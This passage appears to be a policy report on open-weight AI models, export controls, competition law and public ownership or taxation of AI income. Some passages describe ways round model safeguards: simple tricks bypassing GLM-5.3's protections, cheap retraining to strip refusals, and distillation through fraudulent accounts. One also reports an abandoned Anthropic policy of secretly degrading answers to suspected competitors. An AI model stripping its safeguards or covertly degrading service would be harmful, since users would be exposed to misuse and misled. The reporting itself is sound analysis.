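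When closed models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla calculates that a 4.4-month lead lets the best closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. The gap also varies by type of work. Kimi K3 was ahead of closed models at building websites but well behind Claude Fable 5 in a test of professional tasks, where their ratings imply that judges would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time. These comparisons exclude unreleased models, so open models are further behind the frontier than the table shows.

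### Who makes them, and who uses them

The best open-weight models are Chinese. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). They processed 111 trillion of the site's 210 trillion tokens, while the three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion.

American models still earn more from demanding work. Writing software is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of that spending, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (Chen, 2026).

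OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its data probably overstate open models' share of the whole market. But open models are also heavily used on other platforms. In June, they handled nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, a platform for running websites and apps. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main library of open models, in its spring 2026 report, according to Long's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because one copy may never be used while another serves a million people.

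### What this means for governments that rely on them

China has started to decide which AI models can be exported. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and began requiring companies to register before exporting them (China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026).

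The draft would restrict open models only lightly. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), it exempts technology that developers have already published, and new open releases would qualify for nearly automatic licences. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration by 22 October. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

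The controls would matter most to a government that wanted to run a restricted, unpublished Chinese model on its own servers. The draft covers that kind of transfer, but not use of the same model over the internet. China could therefore block a foreign ministry from hosting the model while allowing online access, which gives the ministry less control over its data.

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China (2026) compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at public expense. Models are harder to trace than equipment because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. The committees add that ordinary tests may miss some hidden behaviour. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that widespread adoption of Chinese models would give the Chinese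 Communist Party leverage over other countries.

Renting American models carries a different risk, because the US government can restrict access to them. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later lifted the controls on Fable. A ministry running a downloaded copy of Kimi could have kept using it throughout.

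A sensible government would therefore run a Chinese model on servers it controls, keep it out of defence and intelligence work, and regularly test a replacement. If China stopped releasing open models, switching to the best American one would currently set that government back by about three months. Most public services could tolerate that, provided American companies keep releasing open models.

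### Who would pay for the next open model

Suppose an open model costs $2 billion to train and processes 2,000 trillion tokens before a better one replaces it. To recover the training cost, the developer must charge $1 per million tokens on top of the 25 cents it costs to run the model. But a rival host paid nothing for the training and can sell the same model for 25 cents. Competition between hosts keeps open models cheap, but it also makes their training hard to fund.

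Companies that sell related products or services have a reason to fund open-weight models. Nvidia gains when people run its open Nemotron models because running them requires chips, and Amazon can sell more cloud computing if customers adopt Ergo. Governments may fund them too. According to the House committees, leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, which restores part of the price that open weights were supposed to remove.

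Closed developers may be bearing some of the cost of open models against their will. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic introduced new defences against it in October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). If open developers depend heavily on distillation, successful defences would widen the gap between open and closed models. Open developers would also lose a source of training material if cheap open models ruined closed developers' profits, which Cloutier and colleagues report that investors fear. That has not happened yet, since closed models still take most of the spending on OpenRouter.

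### A release that nobody can undo

A company that rents out a model can block a dangerous user or turn the model off, but it can't do either once it publishes the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing. The House committees put the cost of this retraining at a few thousand dollars of computing.

This became a practical problem in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and offered it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Within about five months, the Chinese company Zhipu had published GLM-5.3, an open model with similarly strong abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulated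 tests, simple tricks got past the model's safeguards at least 64 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's standards agency also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far.

Staged release therefore gave defenders about five extra months, a useful but temporary advantage. Developers of open models can similarly offer a model as an online service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. During that month, it could have withdrawn the model if serious misuse had appeared. A longer wait would help more, but the model would be older by the time others could download it.

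*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models before release. For an open model, the test would have to measure what it can do after someone has removed the safeguards. A model might pass because it could do nothing dangerous that people couldn't already do with other software. However, American law cannot stop a company in China from publishing a model's weights, which leaves a serious gap in testing. The Chinese draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, so the two governments share a concern on which they could base common tests.

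Other critics think that keeping strong models inside a few companies is dangerous. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly make a model's answers worse for people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski also argues that outside researchers find mistakes that a company's own staff miss, and proposes a well-funded research commons where they could work near the frontier. This would address part of the safety objection, because members could study powerful models without publishing every set of weights. Small businesses would not get a cheaper model from the commons until it released one.

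As with wider access to closed models, the case for publishing model weights is strongest once defenders have had time to prepare, and weakest for models that could help someone make biological weapons. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop safer open models because otherwise the world will build on Chinese ones. Safer American models would help careful users, but attackers could still choose whichever model refused the fewest requests.

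### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

Authorities review mergers to stop a large company from buying a firm that might have become its rival. But AI companies can often gain influence over such a firm without buying it. Britain's competition authority spent 15 months examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, then decided in March 2025 that the merger rules did not apply because Microsoft did not control OpenAI. In December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder and other leaders without buying the company.

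Review would catch more of these deals if the law tested for influence over a competitor's decisions, staff or technology. A stricter test would also deprive some start-ups of money, because they need a rich partner to pay for chips. In April 2026, China went as far as ordering Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. But the order was part of an effort to keep Chinese AI in China, so it is a poor model for a competition authority.

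### Limits on exclusive deals

A cloud company could require an AI developer to use only its data centres, or a chip company could favour customers who avoid its rivals. Either practice can keep a cheaper supplier out of the market. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that cloud companies that invested in OpenAI and Anthropic required them to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud.

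In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken promises it made when it bought the networking company Mellanox. These included a promise not to force customers to buy chips and networking equipment together. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so it is hard to tell how much of it was competition policy and how much was bargaining.

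In September 2025, a US federal judge barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app, but the ruling doesn't cover chips. A ban on all long contracts would go too far, because a company that builds a data centre needs some assurance that customers will pay for it. Regulators can instead allow a developer to promise a minimum amount of spending while forbidding terms that stop it from buying elsewhere.

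### Data portability

Over time, an office stores instructions, past conversations and links to its records in the AI service it uses. Portability rules let it take these to a competitor. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the stricter duties of the Digital Markets Act.

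Portability makes it easier to leave an AI developer but doesn't create better alternatives, so it is most useful while several good developers exist, as they do now. Even with portable records, an agent may be hard to replace, because another company's model may follow the same instructions differently.

### Duties to give access

An access duty requires a company to deal with others, including competitors, on fair terms. The judge in the Google case ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors, which could help AI companies build services that search the web. Google appealed in January 2026. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's rule against general-purpose AI chatbots on WhatsApp's business service, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule. The Google case concerns a record of the web and the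 Meta cases concern a way to reach WhatsApp's users, both of which a new AI company needs and cannot easily build.

A duty to sell a frontier model to everyone would conflict with staged release. The law could let developers refuse for safety reasons, but an outside body would have to check those reasons, for example by asking whether the company refused a competitor but served an equally risky customer. Anthropic's abandoned policy would have been easy to judge, because it concerned competition with Anthropic and users would not have known about it.

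### Regulating AI as a utility

Governments often let one company run a power grid, since a second set of wires would be wasteful, and regulate its prices in return. The same approach could apply if one AI company won the whole market. A common formula is

allowed revenue = running costs + loss in value of equipment + fair return on investment.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion of equipment that loses 30 percent of its value each year, running costs of $20 billion a year, and a regulator that allows it a 10 percent return on the equipment. It could then collect $40 billion a year from customers: $20 billion for running costs, $15 billion for depreciation and $5 billion for the return. The regulator would have to decide which training runs were worth paying for. The developer would also have a reason to build too much, because it would earn a return on everything it built.

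Neither the United States nor the European Union sets the price of AI models in this way, so there is no current example to learn from. Price regulation would suit the 2026 market poorly because the price of a model of a given quality falls several-fold a year, and officials would struggle to keep up. A duty to serve all customers without discrimination would be easier to enforce and could apply first to parts of the industry that change slowly, such as cloud computing.

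### Whether more competition would make AI less safe

A company that delays a release for testing can fall behind close rivals, so splitting a leading company in two could push both halves to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) similarly finds, in a mathematical model, that adding competitors can raise the risk of disaster, especially when cutting corners on safety matters more than skill.

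A split would also divide the company's chips and researchers, which might slow both halves. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and no court has broken up an AI developer. Most of the other tools carry less of this risk. Portability and limits on exclusive deals mainly help customers and suppliers choose among existing companies. Open weights probably intensify the race more, because they give every trailing developer a strong model to start from.

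Competition law can also hinder safety. If leading developers agreed to delay a dangerous model, they would look like a cartel, because competitors would be holding back a product together. A government that wanted them to cooperate could grant published safety agreements a narrow exemption that doesn't cover prices, wages or customers.

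## Sharing the income from AI through public ownership and taxes

Open weights and competition can make AI cheaper, but the remaining profit goes to the owners of the companies, chips and data centres. If income shifts from wages to capital as AI takes over more work, low prices will not make up for the loss to people who own no capital. Governments can pass some of the capital income on to citizens by owning shares on their behalf, or by taxing the industry and its owners.

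### How a public wealth fund works

The best-known public wealth funds (also called sovereign wealth funds) began with oil revenue. Norway's is worth more than $2 trillion, and Alaska's has paid residents a yearly dividend for decades, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*. AI companies belong to private shareholders, so to build a similar fund from AI, a government would have to accept donated shares, collect a tax in shares, buy shares with public money, or ask for them in return for help. In August 2025, the United States acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into shares, according to Tom's Hardware.

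Shares usually carry votes. The fund's managers can use them to influence the company, or the law can forbid them to vote so that politicians stay out of its decisions. To last, a fund can pay out only about as much as its investments earn after inflation, often 3 to 5 percent of its value a year. The yearly payment is then

payment per person = stake × company value × payout rate ÷ population.

Suppose AI companies are worth $5 trillion in total, the fund pays out 4 percent, and 340 million people share the money. A 5 percent stake gives each person

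0.05 × $5 trillion × 0.04 ÷ 340 million ≈ $29 a year.

| Public stake | Companies worth $5 trillion | Companies worth $14 trillion | Companies worth $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $29 | $82 | $294 |
| 50% | $294 | $824 | $2,941 |

Replacing wages would take far more. To pay every American $30,000 a year from a 50 percent stake, the companies would have to be worth about $510 trillion, 102 times the assumed $5 trillion. With a 5 percent stake, they would have to be worth 1,020 times that assumed value. Even at $510 trillion, a 4 percent return to all owners would be about $20 trillion a year, roughly two thirds of today's American GDP.

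Companies could earn that much only if machines did most of the world's work and competition did not pass most of the gains to customers. A fund that also owned chipmakers, power companies and firms that use AI would depend less on how the gains were divided among them.

### OpenAI's April paper

OpenAI proposed a fund of this broader kind in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, the April 2026 paper that also contains its "Right to AI". The "Public Wealth Fund" would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the excerpts in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out where the money would come from.

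Altman had been more specific in a 2021 essay, described in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026). Companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year, and every adult would receive cash and shares. On $5 trillion of companies, the levy would raise $125 billion a year, or $368 for each of 340 million people. That is more than the $294 from a 50 percent stake with a 4 percent payout. If the public kept all the shares, it would own 22 percent of the companies after ten years and half after about 27.

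Much of the April paper concerns work and welfare. OpenAI suggested trials of a 32-hour week, and unemployment benefits and wage insurance that rise automatically when job losses pass a set level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). It also proposed benefits that follow workers from job to job, help for people starting businesses, faster expansion of the power grid, and plans for containing dangerous AI systems that nobody can withdraw. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered research grants of up to $100,000. By June it had received more than 400 responses.

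Salvaggio finds the paper hard to reconcile with OpenAI's record. The paper recommends audits and incident reports for AI developers, but OpenAI had lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, which contained similar requirements. Salvaggio acknowledges that the company may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state rather than the federal government making the rules. A fund invested heavily in AI shares would also make social programmes depend on the industry's success. This criticism is stronger because the paper doesn't specify what OpenAI would contribute.

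Nicastro (2026), a free-market critic, argues in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* that governments manage money badly, citing the $1.48 trillion debt of state and local pension plans. But pension plans run up such debts by promising fixed benefits without setting enough money aside. A fund that pays out a percentage of its assets has no fixed benefits to cover, though politicians could still choose its investments badly.

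### Donated stakes and the Sanders bill

OpenAI has since proposed giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company. Talks were at an early stage in July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, so the stake would be worth about $43 billion. If 4 percent of that were paid out each year, each American would get about $5 a year. OpenAI wants other developers to give similar stakes, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports.

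President Trump likes the idea, but officials have disagreed about how to do it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts (investment accounts for children), while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

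Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a much larger stake. On 18 June, he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate as S. 4825. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large models or advanced robots. Each would issue new shares until the Treasury owned half the company. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, so each existing share would represent half as much of the business. Companies that also do other things, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate their AI business.

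*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 percent payout would initially give everyone more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct if the companies are worth $14 trillion, but the fund would need $350 billion in cash every year. The bill says payouts must not require the fund to sell shares. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, and the largest technology companies spend most of their operating profits on data centres. They would have to build less to pay dividends on that scale, unless the fund chose to sell shares anyway.

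The office also says that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses rather than the government. The government would get the shares for free, so it would lose no money it had invested. But the fund would own half of the companies, so it would bear half of any loss in their value, and citizens' payments would shrink.

The tax that Sanders calls one-time would apply to each new company that passed $200 million and to every later issue of shares. If investors put $10 billion into a company, the fund would still have to own half afterwards, so it would gain $5 billion in value without paying, at the expense of the existing private owners. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead of issuing shares, which would make them more fragile.

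| | OpenAI's April paper | Donated stakes | S. 4825 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the assets | Left open | Shares that companies volunteer | New shares equal to half of each company |
| Who votes the shares | Left open | Undecided | A seven-member public commission |
| What people receive | Returns, possibly in cash | Shares in personal accounts, or payments from a fund | Cash and public services |
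| Status in December 2026 | Discussion paper | No public terms | In committee, with no known vote |

BillTrack50 (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Affected companies might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The White House had released no details of its talks by July, according to the same August briefing. Neither side appears to have announced a deal since.

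Diamant reports that in a June survey by the polling firm Verasight, nearly seven in ten Americans supported making AI firms transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64 percent among people who heard that Sanders was behind the idea.

Support might fall once people considered their own savings. Eight large technology companies make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so someone with $100,000 in an index fund has over $40,000 in them. Losing half of that would cost about $20,000, or some 20 years of $1,000 annual payments, though the actual loss would be smaller because the bill takes half of only the companies' AI businesses. The poorer half of households, who own about 1 percent of the shares held by households, would lose almost nothing.

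Gioino also reports an objection from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the government already owned. Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from the public's books, art and conversations. That is a reasonable argument for sharing the proceeds, but it doesn't justify setting the share at half or limiting it to Americans.

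### A tax and a public model instead

Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's goals of sharing the money from AI and influencing how companies behave, but would use a separate policy for each. They would share the money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy data centres use. To influence companies, they would have governments build public models that private ones have to match or beat, citing Switzerland's Apertus as an early example.

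The goals are easier to judge separately, since a tax can succeed even if a public model fails. The public model is the weaker half of the plan. Few of a company's customers would choose a competitor as weak as Apertus, so the company has little reason to change its behaviour. Governments would have to rely on regulation to influence frontier developers.

### What governments could tax

In its paper, OpenAI suggests relying more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns", and considering a tax on automated work, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These taxes would fall on different people.

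| What the government taxes | Who mainly pays | How they could avoid it | Effect on AI's price and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company profits | Shareholders | Shift profits to a low-tax country | Little at first, less investment later if the tax is badly designed |
| Capital gains and dividends | People with large shareholdings | Delay selling, or move abroad | Little direct effect |
| Tokens | Customers | Run an open model themselves | Higher prices, especially for cheap models |
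| Chips and data centres | Their owners in a shortage, customers later | Build in another country | Less computing capacity and higher prices later |
| Automated labour | Firms that replace staff, and their customers | Avoid hiring anyone to replace | Slower adoption where AI saves little |

A profits tax collects little while developers spend more than they earn. Once they are profitable, its effect on investment depends on how it treats losses. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a model that has a one-in-four chance of earning $50 billion and otherwise earns nothing. On average, the project makes $2.5 billion. If the state takes half the profit from a success and gives nothing back after a failure, the project loses $2.5 billion on average and the developer won't attempt it. If the state also refunds half of any loss, the project makes $1.25 billion on average and is still worthwhile.

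Nicastro cites Cato research that links higher corporate taxes to less research and fewer patents. Tax refunds for losses would reduce that problem, particularly for start-ups, which have no other profits to offset their losses. The refunds would also be expensive and unpopular, because the state would be sending money to failed AI companies.

Taxes on investors depend on where the investor lives, so they are harder to avoid by moving a data centre. But a founder who never sells shares owes no capital gains tax on them, and under American law the increase in their value can escape income tax altogether when the shares pass to heirs. Pension funds and charities are largely exempt. To tax AI fortunes this way, a government would have to tax gains before people sell their shares, or when they die.

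A token tax is easy to collect from a few large suppliers, but people who rely on cheap models would face the largest percentage increase in price. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would raise the cost of reading a million tokens with Tencent's Hy4 Flash from 7 cents to 17, but with Gemini 4 Neon only from $3.00 to $3.10. The AI Daily Brief also reports David Friedman's criticism that token counts are a poor guide to value, since a million tokens might produce spam or expert legal analysis. Mandarin text can take two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages 10 to 15 times as many. A percentage tax on the price would avoid most of these problems.

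A tax on chips or data centres would initially come mostly out of their owners' profits. While chips are scarce, owners already charge as much as customers will pay, so they can't easily raise prices to cover the tax. Over several years, companies would build fewer data centres, which would raise prices and could lower wages.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, distinguish between AI that people buy for themselves and AI that firms use to produce something else. If a law office uses AI to review a builder's contract, a token tax raises the price of the review, then the cost of the building, and then the rent. A value-added tax avoids this build-up because each business reclaims the tax on what it buys, so only the final customer pays. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by the same economists, finds that consumption taxes may become the main source of revenue if AI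 displaces workers. A flat consumption tax takes a larger share of poor people's income, so the government would have to return much of the money to them.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant stage, in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources themselves. Taxing what humans consume would then miss most of the economy. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting a forest, where cutting more today leaves less to grow. Suppose AI capital grows 10 percent a year. A state that takes 4 percent of the capital each year collects less at first than one that takes all the growth, but its annual revenue is higher after about 16 years. The best rate depends on how much people value income today over income later.

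The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that such plans rest on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change. That is a good reason not to introduce a large tax on computing now, but a weaker reason not to prepare for several possible outcomes.

A tax on automated labour could discourage automation that barely saves anything. If software reviews a contract for $95 and a lawyer charges $100, a $6 tax on the automated review would keep the lawyer employed and cost the economy only $5. If the software costs $20, the employer would still automate and the state would collect $6. Officials would struggle to decide what counts as automation, though. Layoffs would be a poor guide, because employers have so far reduced hiring more than they have laid people off, and a new firm that has never employed a lawyer has none to lay off. Lower payroll taxes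 would also make people cheaper relative to software, without requiring officials to define automation.

### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed a voluntary alternative called the Windfall Clause. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a very high level, such as 1 percent of world output. Signing costs little, because most companies will never earn that much.

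Suppose world output is $120 trillion, so the threshold is $1.2 trillion, and a company has promised 20 percent of everything it earns above that threshold. If the company earned $2 trillion in a year, it would give away $160 billion, or about $20 for each person in the world. Unlike the American funds, the clause could send that money to people in any country.

The company would have to keep its promise when it was most powerful and had the most to gain from escaping it. OpenAI, for example, capped its first investors' returns in 2019 at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit, but replaced the cap with ordinary shares when it reorganised in October 2025. A clause would be more reliable if outsiders could enforce it in court and if it bound any company that acquired the developer's technology. Even then, rivals that never signed would keep all their profits.

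### Cash, shares or computing

The simplest way to share the money is a universal basic income, which gives everyone regular cash payments without conditions. People can spend cash on rent or food, and they don't need to understand investing or AI. But paying 340 million people $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, while a 50 percent stake in AI companies worth $5 trillion would pay out only about $100 billion. Payments from a fund can also vary a lot from year to year. Alaska's Permanent Fund paid eligible residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 each in 2025.

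While the fund is small, cash does more if the government gives it to people who have lost income. The same $100 billion that would give everyone $294 could give five million displaced workers $20,000 each. The automatic benefits in OpenAI's paper would work this way, but they would help people who lost a job more easily than graduates who never got one.

A government could instead give the shares directly to people, as Altman, Bessent and Anthropic have suggested in some form. A 50 percent stake in $5 trillion of companies comes to about $7,350 per person, and a 5 percent stake to $735. Owners can reinvest their returns, and shares are harder to take away than a benefit. However, people who need money tend to sell. Many Russians quickly sold the vouchers they received when the state privatised its companies in the 1990s, and ownership ended up in few hands. A ban on selling for some years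 would prevent this but would also stop families from using the money in an emergency.

People could also receive computing instead of cash, as in Altman's "universal basic compute". At early November's average price of $0.89 per million tokens, $294 would buy about 330 million tokens. That could help someone start a business, but recipients could only use tokens to pay rent if they found a buyer for them. A fixed number of tokens also loses value as prices fall, and a share in a particular data centre loses value as its chips age. Computing allotments make most sense for students and researchers who need AI more than cash. Cash is more useful for everyone else because it can buy both tokens and groceries.

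### When the regulator owns shares

A government that profits from AI companies may be reluctant to restrict them. If a new safety rule cut the value of the companies covered by S. 4825 by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion, and each person's yearly payment would fall from $1,029 to $926. Voters would notice the smaller payment right away, but they wouldn't hear about an accident that the rule had prevented.

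Nathan Sanders and Schneier argue that AI companies are open to public ownership for this reason, expecting to get back more in favourable policy than they give up in shares. They cite Norway, where they say dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, also suggests the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. The timing of OpenAI's offer fits this suspicion but doesn't prove it. News of the 5 percent stake came six days after the company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but Altman had first pitched the idea in early 2025.

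Taxes create some of the same temptation, because a state that takes a fifth of company profits also gains when those profits grow. But share prices react immediately to any rule that might reduce future profits, including monopoly profits. A finance minister would therefore see the cost of regulation much sooner with shares than with a tax.

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes holding the public's shares in AI companies in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate and buy AI, and capping or suspending the fund's voting rights. The companies would get no protection from competition law, liability or bankruptcy. These limits would make a public stake safer, but they would remove the control that Senator Sanders wants.

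S. 4825 takes the opposite approach. Its commission would appoint directors who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would write the lists from which all seven commissioners are chosen. A party that controlled both chambers would therefore write every list, although at most four commissioners could belong to it. These few political appointees would have great influence over every leading American developer. The American Action Forum adds that directors who sit on rival boards and share the same goals could end up coordinating competitors, even though the bill forbids it.

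Control of AI companies and income from them are easier to manage separately. A public fund that held non-voting shares across the whole economy would lose money when an AI company harmed other businesses, so it would have less reason to protect that company. Independent regulators with no financial stake in the result could then set the safety rules.

### Countries without AI companies

Americans and Chinese people own most of the companies that build frontier models, so national funds would leave out most of the world's people. No American proposal would share returns with everyone in the world. If the United States did so with the returns from a 50 percent stake in $5 trillion of companies, each of the 8.2 billion people would receive about $12 a year.

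Other countries can buy shares, but the poorest cannot afford many. A country of 50 million people with an average income of $2,000 a year would need a fund of about $368 billion, nearly four times its yearly output, to pay everyone $294 a year. That assumes the fund pays out 4 percent of its value each year. Richer countries can invest in their own developers. Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Kalash reports that India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. Such stakes pay off only if the local companies succeed against much larger rivals.

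A country can also tax AI where people use it, even if the supplier is abroad. Suppose 10 million people in the same country each spend $5 a month on foreign AI services. A 10 percent tax on that $600 million a year would raise up to $60 million, or $1.20 per resident, but it would make AI more expensive for local users. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital companies. If competition between foreign developers halved the price instead, the same users would save $300 million a year.
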